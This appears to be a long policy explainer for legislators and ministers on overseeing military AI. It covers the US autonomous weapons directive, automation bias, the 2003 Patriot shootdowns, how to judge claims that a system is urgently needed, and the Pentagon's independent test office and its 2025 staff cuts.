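The vagueness has some merit, because a missile-defence crew and a drone operator need different amounts of time, and a single minimum would be too long for one or too short for the other. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job was to update the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technologies.

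People usually learn what a flexible standard means from past decisions, but most of these are not public. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed. A legislator therefore cannot compare the army's drone with an earlier weapon that reviewers rejected because it left people too little to do. The directive also sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of alerts per operator. It calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit, but does not expressly require a record of each decision to attack.

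Decision-support systems largely fall outside the directive because it governs weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2012) also covered only weapons, so the 2023 text probably just made an existing limit explicit when it added an exclusion for systems that are not weapons.

Whether the directive covers the army's recogniser depends on how the software is used. If it runs on an armed drone and marks vehicles for the operator, it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon. If it runs at headquarters and lists vehicles for pilots to bomb, it is not a weapon, and the directive's requirements for testing and human judgment do not apply. Every bomb dropped would still count as under human control, because a person chose the target from the list.

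Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the department used many such systems to plan strikes in the Iran war. He described planners asking software which targets to attack, with what, and how to organise the attacks. Normally, many people with different expertise plan strikes together and check one another. If software takes over most of their work, the officer who approves the plan loses the colleagues who might have noticed a mistake.

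The directive also does not cover the whole government. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it does not bind the CIA, which has actively used armed drones abroad. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which is that people can switch off a system that misbehaves. Yet officials admitted that the department's AI projects do not always follow its guidelines closely, as Eisner reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The projects that GAO examined included weapons for target recognition.

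### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

President Trump's 90-day deadline for the department to update the directive passed on 3 September 2026. The department seems to have published no new text by early December, so outsiders must still check claims against the 2023 version. The department may have finished an update without releasing it.

The White House told the department to make the new text respect "the chain of command and operational authorities" and to review it every year. Yearly review makes sense because the technology changes so fast. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy might be out of date within six months. But the memorandum, which calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, never mentions human judgment. A drone that attacks unless someone stops it could meet all four requirements. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex,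 so most legislators and all voters may be unable to read some of the rules on military AI.

In the letter that asked about friendly fire, Senator Gallego also warned that an enemy might provoke it by manipulating systems the military had fielded too quickly. Horowitz was less concerned because he trusts the armed forces to want weapons that work, but he thought Congress should write into law the human role in decisions to use force. In July, Just Security argued for updating the directive's definitions but not overhauling them. When a new text appears, a civilian can start by comparing the wording on human judgment, then the list of exemptions.

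### Why people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias can lead an operator to accept a system's wrong answer even when the operator has enough time and a clear picture of the situation.

In the previous section's farmland example, the recogniser wrongly labels 5% of the 9,900 harmless objects as tanks. Suppose that operators working without it make the same mistake 5% of the time. The army might multiply the two figures and report that the recogniser and the operator would both mistake only 0.25% of harmless objects, or about 25, for tanks. That is correct only if the operators' errors are unrelated to the machine's. If operators who have already seen the label "tank" accept 60% of the false alerts, both will mistake 3% of the objects (5% × 60%), or 297, for tanks. The minister should therefore ask what share of false alerts operators accept, since their accuracy when working alone can be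 badly misleading.

Researchers measure this by giving people advice and seeing whether they follow it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little were more likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers react the same way, a short introductory course might make an operator more trusting without making her better at spotting errors.

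Random advice from a machine can make people's judgments much less accurate. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked civilian volunteers to tell enemies from civilians in a simulated drone mission, and then had a robot agree or disagree at random. When it disagreed, most people changed their answer, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

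There is less evidence from military personnel. The 2026 studies of West Point cadets and war-college officers, described earlier, were more encouraging, but neither tested serving operators during hours of real alerts with lives at stake. An army with such operators could run that experiment itself, and a minister can ask whether it has done so.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. Humans were "in the loop" both times, according to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), but automation contributed to their failure to understand what the system was doing.

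The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado's loss shows how limited the human role can be. The crew's screen showed a symbol for an incoming anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like theirs. The Tornado did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and if the symbol was right, they could have died by holding fire. They lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a wider view of the airspace, and their training had focused on recognising generic threats and had not prepared them to spot false alarms. They were legally and physically able to hold fire, but almost all the information they had favoured shooting.

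They did not have information on how rare real targets were. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later counted nine engagements with ballistic missiles during the campaign, amid about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. With so many friendly flights for each enemy missile, even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to kill someone. The board also found that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

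The 2023 directive would probably exempt a Patriot battery defending a base from senior review, because the battery is an operator-supervised weapon used against sudden attack. The exemption is reasonable, since a crew that hesitates over a real missile may die. But it means that senior civilians give the least scrutiny to the weapons that leave people the least time to think. They should at least ask how the crew would recognise a false alarm.

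After the second shootdown, poor human control also led the American military to effectively take the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. If officers resist questions about what operators see and how long they have, a minister can point out that these questions are partly meant to keep the weapon in service.

### What to ask about the recogniser

Suppose the army says that its drone proposes targets and an operator approves each one. To judge this claim, the minister mostly needs records that the army could keep during exercises and operations.

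| What to ask for | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| A log of every alert, with the picture shown, the operator's answer and the time taken | Whether anyone can reconstruct a decision afterwards |
| Alerts per operator in the busiest hour, and the shortest decision times as well as the median | Whether operators have time to look, since an average hides the rush when many alerts arrive together |
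| The override rate, beside the share of alerts that later proved false | Whether operators reject about as many alerts as they should |
| Results from false alerts that testers secretly planted in exercises | Whether operators reject the right ones |
| Operators' answers before and after they see the machine's label | How far the label changes their minds |
| What the drone does if the operator is silent or the link fails | Whether silence means consent to an attack |
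| How many attempts to call off an attack came too late | Whether the "stop" button works in practice |
| What happened to operators who refused alerts that turned out to be real | Whether people can refuse without damaging their careers |

The override rate is the share of the machine's proposals that operators reject. Whether high or low, it cannot show on its own that the army's operators are careful, because the right rate depends on how many of the alerts are false. Over the farmland in the previous section, the recogniser produced 590 alerts, of which only 95 were real targets, so a perfect operator would reject 495 of them, or 84%. If, according to the log, operators rejected 10%, they approved 531 attacks, at least 436 of them on something other than a tank. Where half the objects are tanks, 95% of the alerts are right, and a perfect operator would reject only about 5%.

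Even an 84% override rate could come from an operator who rejects alerts at random. Testers could check for this by, for example, mixing 100 false alerts and 100 real ones into an exercise. An operator who rejects 90 of the false alerts and 5 of the real ones is exercising judgment, one who rejects 50 of each is guessing, and one who rejects 5 of each is approving almost everything. The minister can then decide whether stopping 90 of 100 mistaken attacks justifies missing 5 of 100 real targets.

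The timings need the same care. If the 590 alerts arrive evenly over a four-hour flight, a single operator has about 24 seconds for each. If checking a vehicle properly on the video takes 40 seconds, the operator can check at most 360 alerts, and the other 230 will expire or be approved without a proper check. The army could add a second operator. It could also have the recogniser show only the alerts with the highest confidence scores, or make the drone hold its fire whenever an alert expires, but either would miss some targets. Until the army tells the minister which option it chose, she does not know what "under human control" means for this drone.

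She should also have someone outside the programme choose which logs to examine. Ten decisions that an auditor draws at random from the busiest hour would be better evidence than ten well-considered ones that the army picks, even if the army is hiding nothing.

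## How can a civilian judge a claim that AI is urgently needed?

The army also claims that it needs the drone because a rival has one. Much of the evidence for this concerns another country and is secret, so a minister cannot simply ask for a test log. She can still examine each of the several assumptions behind the claim, because the drone is urgently needed only if all of them are true.

### What the claim assumes

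| What the army assumes | Evidence that bears on it | What is usually classified |
|---|---|---|
| The rival has the capability or soon will | Captured drones, combat footage, purchases, test flights | Most of it, especially the sources |
| The capability matters in battle | Results from recent wars and exercises | Weaknesses that exercises exposed |
| This system is an answer to it | Trials against a copy of the rival's drone | The rival's tactics and some trial results |
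| Nothing cheaper or safer would do as well | Costs and trials of jammers, nets and decoys | How well jamming works, but little about cost |
| Waiting would cost more than a mistake | Likelihood of war, known faults, time needed to fix them | Warnings of war |

"A rival has one" could mean a prototype at an arms fair or thousands of drones with trained crews. Even if the rival has thousands, the army's drone would not defend against them, because a drone that finds enemy tanks does not stop enemy drones from finding the army's tanks. It may still be worth buying to destroy tanks, but then the minister should compare it with other ways to destroy them.

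A claim can be weak even when each assumption behind it is plausible. If the minister is 80% sure of each of the five assumptions, given that those above it in the table are true, she should be only about 33% sure that all five are true (0.8⁵). That may justify a cheap purchase, but it is a poor reason to skip a test.

The expected loss from waiting depends heavily on how likely war is. Suppose that testing the drone in fog takes six months, that the chance of war in that time is 5%, and that 200 more soldiers would die if the army fought without the drone. The expected loss from waiting is 10 lives. Suppose also that an untested drone has a 30% chance of a hidden fault, which would kill 100 people by mistake in any war over the next five years. If the chance of such a war is 40%, the expected loss from skipping the test is 12 lives (30% × 40% × 100), so waiting is slightly better. If war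 has already begun, the expected loss is 200 lives from waiting and 30 from skipping the test. These numbers are invented, and counting soldiers and bystanders equally is a political choice, but an army that claims a system is urgently needed should be able to supply its own estimates.

Unlike most legislators and all voters, the minister can read the intelligence. She should ask both the army and the intelligence agencies how confident they are in it, and whether any agency disagrees. Secrecy about the rival does not justify withholding the price of a jammer or the drone's test results.

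### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In November the American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* collects CIA histories and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that show how little evidence there was for such figures.

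According to Kaplan, the number 500 came from an earlier scare about bombers. Air force analysts had worked out how many bombers the Soviet Union would need to attack the United States and assumed it was building that many. CIA economists then studied photographs of the bombers' tail numbers. The last digits ran only from 0 to 4, which suggested that the factory built planes in batches of five, not ten as the air force had assumed. After Sputnik, air force intelligence replaced bombers with missiles in its estimate but kept the number 500.

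By August 1960 the agencies disagreed so much that their joint estimate set out rival forecasts.

| Soviet ICBMs in place | Air force | CIA | Army and navy | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | About 200 | Between the other two | About 50 | 4 |
| Mid-1963 | 700 | 400 | 200 | 91 |

The air force gained most from high estimates of the Soviet force, which justified more American bombers and missiles and a larger air force share of the budget. The army and navy, which competed for the same money, gave low estimates. Companies and politicians had interests too. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the maker of the Atlas ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington, who hoped to run for president in 1960, took up the cause.

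Self-interest explains only part of the error. The CIA didn't stand to gain from a missile buildup, yet its forecast for mid-1963 was more than four times too high, and even the army and navy forecast twice the true figure. The agencies all expected the Soviet Union to deploy large numbers of the missile it kept testing. But that missile was too unwieldy for large-scale deployment, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing when he boasted of mass production. A minister should therefore look for shared assumptions as well as for people with something to gain.

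In early 1960 a CIA analyst reported that nobody had identified a single operational Soviet launch site. The air force answered that the agencies were missing the evidence, and nobody could refute this because American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Day points out in *Of myths and missiles* that air force generals could argue the worst case for as long as the uncertainty lasted.

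The CORONA satellite programme ended the dispute over the missile gap. Its first successful flight, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 spy-plane flights combined. By September 1961, US intelligence agencies had these photographs and reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West. They cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States had been ahead, probably from as early as 1959.

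AI is harder to count than missiles. A satellite can photograph a rival's drones but cannot show whether their software works, so captured drones and footage of what they hit and missed would be better evidence. A minister should also ask whether an estimate describes what the rival could do, intends to do or has done. In January 1960 the US defense secretary, Thomas Gates, explained that there was no missile gap because intelligence agencies now judged what the Soviet Union intended to build rather than what it could build. Senators were suspicious of the change, but the new method was more accurate.

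### McNamara's systems analysts

Robert McNamara became defense secretary in January 1961 and recruited civilian economists and mathematicians to examine what the armed services asked for. Their approach, called systems analysis, started from a purpose, such as deterring a nuclear attack. They listed the ways any service could achieve it, estimated the lifetime cost of each, and asked how much more another billion dollars would achieve. The services had previously planned their budgets largely in isolation, so nobody had routinely compared the navy's missile submarines with the air force's bombers.

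Alain Enthoven, who led the analysts, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith described the work in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The analysts calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy about 76% of Soviet industry, and that 800 would destroy about 77%. Doubling the warheads would kill many more people but hardly strengthen a threat that was already overwhelming. This gave McNamara a reason to limit the missile force when generals wanted more. The analysts also doubted the usual claim that 175 Soviet divisions faced far fewer NATO ones. They found that Soviet divisions were much smaller than American ones and that many were only partly manned, so NATO's position was far from hopeless.

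Many officers resented the analysts. General Thomas White, a former air force chief of staff, complained about "pipe-smoking, tree-full-of-owls" defence intellectuals who lacked experience of war. Critics also argued that the analysts gave too much weight to whatever they could count, and that a precise answer could hide a doubtful assumption. The F-111 is a common example of what went wrong under McNamara. He made the air force and navy share the aircraft to save money, a decision that was more his than the analysts'. The navy's version became too heavy and never entered service.

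The most serious charge is that McNamara's faith in numbers, such as counts of enemy dead, misled the government in Vietnam. Enthoven and Smith replied that their office had little say in the strategy. The office's studies had found that the enemy usually chose when to fight and could therefore limit its losses, which undermined the American plan to wear it down. This is a reasonable defence of the analysts, though not of McNamara.

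The same approach would help with the recogniser. Suppose the army expects to lose 100 vehicles to the rival's drones. Nets costing $10 million would save 20 of them. Jammers costing $60 million would save 40% of the other 80, or 32, at just under $2 million per vehicle. Armed drones that hunt the rival's launch vehicles would cost $300 million and save half of the remaining 48, or 24, at $12.5 million per vehicle. On these invented figures, the minister should buy the nets and jammers first.

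The answer changes if the rival's drones can find targets without a radio link, because jamming the link would achieve nothing. The armed drones would save 40 of 80 vehicles, at $7.5 million each, and might be worth buying. The decision therefore depends on this one technical fact, which is probably classified, and the minister should ask how the army knows it.

### Civilians in a hurry

Sometimes civilians themselves claim that AI is urgently needed. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued that the Department of War had historically used too little AI, according to INSS. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy to make the department an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). The strategy says that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". It does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means getting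 a system to do what its makers intend.

The strategy creates seven "pace-setting projects", ranging from drone swarms to office software, whose leaders must report progress every month. It calls for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release. It requires officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing, certification, contracting and hiring, and it sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. It also requires the "any lawful use" terms that led to the dispute with Anthropic.

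The case for speed rests partly on recent wars. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, 20 people in an American army corps using Maven found targets about as well as a unit of more than 2,000 had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war with Iran, commanders reportedly received information in minutes that used to take hours or days. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, credits AI-guided drones in Ukraine with decisive tactical advantages and notes that small, cheap drones can destroy expensive crewed equipment. If an enemy changes its tactics every few weeks, a system that takes two years to approve may be useless by the time it arrives.

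Officials may also be biased towards delay. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action, even when the results are the same. An official who approves a faulty drone may face an inquiry, while one who delays a good drone will probably never hear about the soldiers it would have saved. Hegseth's order can be read as a correction for this bias, and some correction is probably justified.

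The weakest part of the strategy is its account of the race. It says that the United States already leads its adversaries in adopting military AI, but its public text gives no estimate of what any rival can do. It describes its classified annex only as covering special initiatives. A country with a lead may have good reasons to hurry, but it usually has time for a test. A lead in technology also does not guarantee an advantage in war, a point participants raised about national AI policy in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*. The Australian article concludes that recent wars show an evolution in warfare and that a revolution would also require new organisations, doctrine and culture.

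In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, the Dutch defence researchers Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), one of them a serving officer, describe how such urgency can spread. Technology executives give talks about agile enemies with autonomous weapons and present their own products as the solution. Policymakers then repeat the message at home. Lanphier played much the same role as these executives in the missile gap. Lindelauf and Meerveld advise armed forces not to speed up deployment out of fear of falling behind other states.

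Speed can also be counterproductive if a system's mistakes make its users lose trust in it, as happened with the Patriot in 2003. Scharre, writing for CNAS, wants faster adoption, but he attributes the delays to slow procurement, bureaucracy and military culture, and calls it a fallacy to blame policies or ethical worries. If he is right, weakening the safety checks would save little time. Faster targeting may also produce more destruction. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, imagines human analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. An army with that many targets may strike many it would once have left alone, without breaking the law or getting closer to victory.

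Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department now measures success by the rate of adoption rather than reliability. This overstates the problem, because the department's strategy also requires officials to measure AI's effect on missions. But deployment speed is much easier to measure, so it may well dominate the monthly reports. The strategy also relies on learning from mistakes in the field, which requires someone to record them. Eisner reported that three of the ten project officials GAO surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

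Hegseth's argument is convincing for software that drafts routine documents, where a mistake usually does little harm and someone can correct it. It is much less convincing for a weapon, especially in peacetime and after cuts to the Pentagon's test office, yet the strategy applies the same general judgment to both. The president's memorandum of June 2026 is more careful because, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, it makes assurance a term of the contract.

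### Do civilians or officers drive innovation?

Political scientists disagree about whether armed forces need civilians to push them to change how they fight. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen argued that they usually do. Large organisations dislike uncertainty, and new ways of fighting create a lot of it, so armed forces tend to keep their habits until they lose a war or civilians step in. Civilians are most likely to step in when they fear an attack, and they often rely on maverick officers for the knowledge they lack. Posen's best-known example is Britain in the late 1930s, when ministers made the Royal Air Force put more money into fighters, although its leaders preferred bombers. Those fighters helped win the Battle of Britain in 1940.

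Stephen Rosen replied in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that peacetime innovation comes from inside the armed forces. He argued that it succeeds when respected senior officers develop a new idea of how to win and create careers for younger officers who can carry it out. Mavericks seldom have the standing to do this. Admiral William Moffett helped establish aircraft carriers in the US Navy between the world wars partly by making sure that aviators could rise to command them. Rosen also disputed Posen's British case, because the air force had been developing its air defences since the First World War, long before the ministers intervened.

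Both explanations can be true of the same event. In 1962 McNamara ordered the US Army to take a bold new look at helicopters, and the army created a division that moved by air. But McNamara needed the expertise of army aviators on his staff, and they had helped to draft the order because they needed a civilian's authority behind it.

On Posen's view, Hegseth's pressure may be necessary to overcome military habits. Rosen's view suggests that it will achieve little unless officers can build careers on AI. Under the strategy, each service chief must appoint an AI integration lead within 30 days, but officers get no new path to promotion. Neither theory shows that a particular innovation is wise. The British ministers chose well partly because fighters were cheaper than bombers and answered a specific threat. A minister can check whether the same is true of the recogniser.

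### How far officers trust AI

If Posen is right about military habits, officers should be reluctant to use AI, and recent studies offer some support for this. In 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at two American war colleges and measured their trust in hypothetical AI systems on a scale from 0 to 1. Trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with a human. He had expected officers to trust AI more if adversaries also used it, but this made no clear difference. One officer worried that China might have learned to counter any technology it had adopted. The argument that a rival has a system may therefore persuade politicians more than it reassures the people who would use it.

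The West Point study by Kahn and colleagues found both enthusiasm and doubt. Each figure below is the percentage of people who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement | 236 cadets | 702 members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| AI is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| AI is more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |

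In the easier tasks, the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for the public. But they failed to follow correct advice in 44.4% of trials, about as often as the public did. Some may simply have been confident in their own answer. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the armed forces.

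In the largest of these studies, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky and two colleagues built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the system, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information. The study found no automation bias, but people may be more careful in an experiment than during weeks of real strikes.

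Distrusting a system can also cause harm. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve weapons they do not trust. A minister who hears that the officers have approved the recogniser should therefore also ask whether they would rely on it.

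### When officers are the more cautious party

Suppose a minister wants a drone in service by spring, and the army's testers tell her that it fails in fog. Her "right to be wrong" allows her to field it anyway, just as it would allow her to wait if the army were in a hurry. Officers who quietly add reviews until spring has passed are shirking, even if their doubts are sound.

The minister should examine officers' caution as closely as their enthusiasm. They may object because the drone attacks tractors or because it threatens the tank crews' jobs. To tell these apart, she can ask which test it failed and what result would satisfy them. This works only if reports of faults reach her. In a department that ranks its AI projects partly by speed and tells everyone to remove blockers, an officer who reports a fault may look like a blocker. Hegseth could reduce that risk by requiring each monthly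 report to list known faults and any objections from testers.

Congress has particular reason to hear such objections, since it cannot assume that the department's appointed leaders will raise them. It can also protect a check by writing it into law, because the Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, by Courtney, a navy officer, says the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 already sets binding AI rules alongside Hegseth's demand for speed. Elected civilians made those rules, so an officer who follows them is not resisting civilian control, even if doing so slows a project.

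Some officers would go further. The Australian article argues that the military profession should lead in setting ethical limits on AI and should not wait for policymakers. That is compatible with civilian control while ministers have made no decision, provided they can overrule the limits later. If officers kept a stricter limit after a minister had lawfully rejected it, they would be making policy. (They must still refuse an order that is clearly illegal.)

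If the minister orders the drone into service despite the fog, she should put in writing her decision, the known fault, why she thinks waiting would be worse, and when she will review the evidence. The army could then carry out the order without pretending that the drone is ready, and if it hits a tractor in the fog, the legislature would know who had accepted that risk.

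## What do independent test offices check, and what can stop them?

A minister can put a fault in writing only if somebody has found it and told her. In the United States, finding and reporting faults is largely the job of the Pentagon test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The armed services run most of the tests, but the office decides whether those tests are realistic enough, analyses the results and reports them to people outside the service that wants the weapon.

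### The Sergeant York and the Bradley

Until 1983 the services ran the operational tests of their own weapons and told Congress what the results meant. That year the Senate voted 91 to 5 to create an independent office, according to a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, attribute the vote to scandals over poor testing, including those over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York air-defence gun.

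The Sergeant York was a pair of cannon on a tank chassis, with a radar and computer that were supposed to find aircraft, rank them and aim the guns. According to press accounts, the guns swung towards the stand where senior officers were sitting during a demonstration in 1982. The army ordered the first production models a few months later. In 1985 the new test office oversaw realistic trials, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger then cancelled the gun, saying that the small improvement it offered was not worth the extra money. The government had already spent about $1.8 billion on it. The office could not cancel weapons itself, but it gave Weinberger an assessment of the results that did not come from the army.

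The dispute over the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry, came just after the 1983 law and led Congress to extend it. James Burton, an air force colonel in the defense secretary's office, wanted the army to fire anti-tank weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition. He complained that the army was avoiding a realistic test, for example by filling the fuel tanks with water. The army replied that it needed to measure the damage from each hit before a fire destroyed the evidence. In 1986 Congress required "live fire" tests on vehicles loaded for combat, and the army later improved the Bradley's protection.

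Both kinds of test were useful. An engineer can learn more about how armour fails from a vehicle that doesn't burn, but only a loaded one shows how many soldiers would survive.

### What the office can and cannot do

By law, the director is a civilian whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The president can dismiss the director but must give Congress the reasons. The office's main powers apply automatically only to the most expensive weapons, which the law calls major defence acquisition programmes.

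| Subject | What the director can do | What the director cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Test plans | Refuse a plan that is too small or unrealistic, which stops operational testing from starting | Make the service pay for a better one |
| Data | See any departmental record he or she considers necessary, and send observers to tests | See data that a company was allowed to keep |
| Reporting | Go straight to the secretary without another official's approval, and report to Congress | Make either of them act |
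| Production | Report on the test before the department decides on full-rate production | Veto the purchase |

Before the department can approve full-rate production, the stage at which a factory starts making a weapon in large numbers, the director must report whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. "Effective" means that a unit can carry out its mission with the weapon, and "suitable" covers matters such as reliability, safety and training. Congress must also receive the report, so legislators will know if a secretary buys a weapon that failed. The office can embarrass a secretary but not overrule one, which fits Feaver's view that civilians have a right to be wrong.

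This timing works better for tanks than for software. By the time the report comes out, the army may already have bought hundreds of weapons at the lower production rate and sent some into combat. With the recogniser, the engineers may also have retrained the model several times since the test. The Defense Science Board (2024) recommended that the department replace tests tied to stages of a purchase with continuous testing that extends into training and operations.

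The director can also oversee cheaper programmes. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a programme can join the office's oversight list if Congress or the department takes a strong interest in it, or if it provides a critical capability. The army's armed drone would probably have to qualify in one of these ways, because the army could buy thousands of cheap drones without spending enough to make the programme a major one.

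### Other testers

Before the office sees a weapon, the company and the army's programme office have usually run developmental tests to find out whether it meets its specification. The Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment, which belongs to the department's research and engineering branch, acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that many AI components have become difficult to test comprehensively.

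Each service also has an operational test agency, which has ordinary soldiers, sailors or pilots try the weapon. The agency reports to the service's leaders, not to the programme's managers, so it can tell the managers that their drone fails. But it still works for leaders who may want the drone.

The CDAO instead provides guides and software tools that project teams can use to test AI models. These are helpful because few teams could write such tools themselves, but the CDAO is also responsible for spreading AI through the department. A minister who hears that the recogniser "passed its tests" should ask which of these bodies ran them and whether the Pentagon test office approved the test plan.

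### What the office found in 2025

In fiscal 2025 the director approved 28 overall test strategies and 87 detailed plans, and refused one of each because the services had not set aside enough resources to check that their simulations matched reality. Many approvals came with requirements, such as testing every intended function or covering arctic and tropical conditions. The low number of refusals could mean that the services fix their plans during negotiations, or that the office is reluctant to refuse them.

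The office judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. The reasons for the lower ratings included units receiving systems before any operational test, and test versions that differed from the ones in service. In 10 of its 28 evaluation reports, the office had too little data from early testing or early fielding to reach a full judgment.

The office was able to judge the effectiveness of 11 systems. It found 4 (36%) effective, 4 partly effective and 3 ineffective. Over the previous nine years, it had rated 89 of 167 systems effective, or 53%. With only 11 systems, chance alone would produce a share as low as 36% about one year in five, so the longer record is more informative. About half the systems in that record were not rated fully effective, although their developers and services had presumably thought them ready to test.

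### What it has said about AI

The office's public statements about AI mostly concern what testers lack. In January 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that testers did not have the right facilities, tools or expertise to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies such as AI. The office spent part of 2024 completing a manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, according to DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024. The department issued the manual in December 2024.

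In the *Test and Evaluation Resources* chapter of its next annual report, published in March 2026, DOT&E asks for more specialists in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. It also wants simulated ranges where testers can run an autonomous system's real hardware and software under combat-like conditions.

Elsewhere in the report, the office promises to keep studying operators' fatigue, workload and frustration, because the department plans to use AI extensively. It notes that surveys are often the only way to measure these. For the recogniser, logs and planted false alarms would also help, because an operator who has stopped checking alerts may sincerely report that the work is going well.

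The office has published much less about particular AI systems. DOT&E lists a May 2024 early operational assessment of the Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel, a robotic boat that the Marine Corps developed to launch small attack drones. The fiscal 2025 report has no entry for the boat or for Maven, although it has one for a family of air-launched army drones. A missing entry doesn't prove that nobody tested a system, because the office may oversee a programme without giving it an entry. But legislators who rely on the public report would learn very little about whether the military's target-recognition software works, although they would learn a good deal about trucks and torpedoes.

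### The 2025 cuts

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to reduce its staff and eliminate functions that duplicated others or that the law did not require. GAO reviewed the results a year later. The table, from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), shows the office's authorised civilian posts.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
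| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher starting figure from the same review, with 126 civilian positions before the cuts, 106 of them filled. The two totals probably count different groups of staff. Either way, the office lost about two-thirds or more of its posts within weeks and had regained only some of them by January. Most of the new posts went to space, cyber, and air and naval warfare. The part that would presumably oversee an army drone had 5 posts instead of 19.

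The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The fall overstates the loss of oversight, because the department had cancelled or merged some programmes and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group, gives lower totals of 251 before the cut and 152 after, perhaps because the public list omits some programmes.

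The army's planned successor to many of its Black Hawk helicopters was among the programmes removed from the oversight list, according to an earlier letter from Warren and Norcross published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). They also complained that on 5 August 2025 the department had told Warren that 251 programmes were under oversight. Two days later, the test office posted a list without 94 of them. The list was dated 31 July, so the answer Warren received was already out of date, whether or not anyone meant to mislead her.

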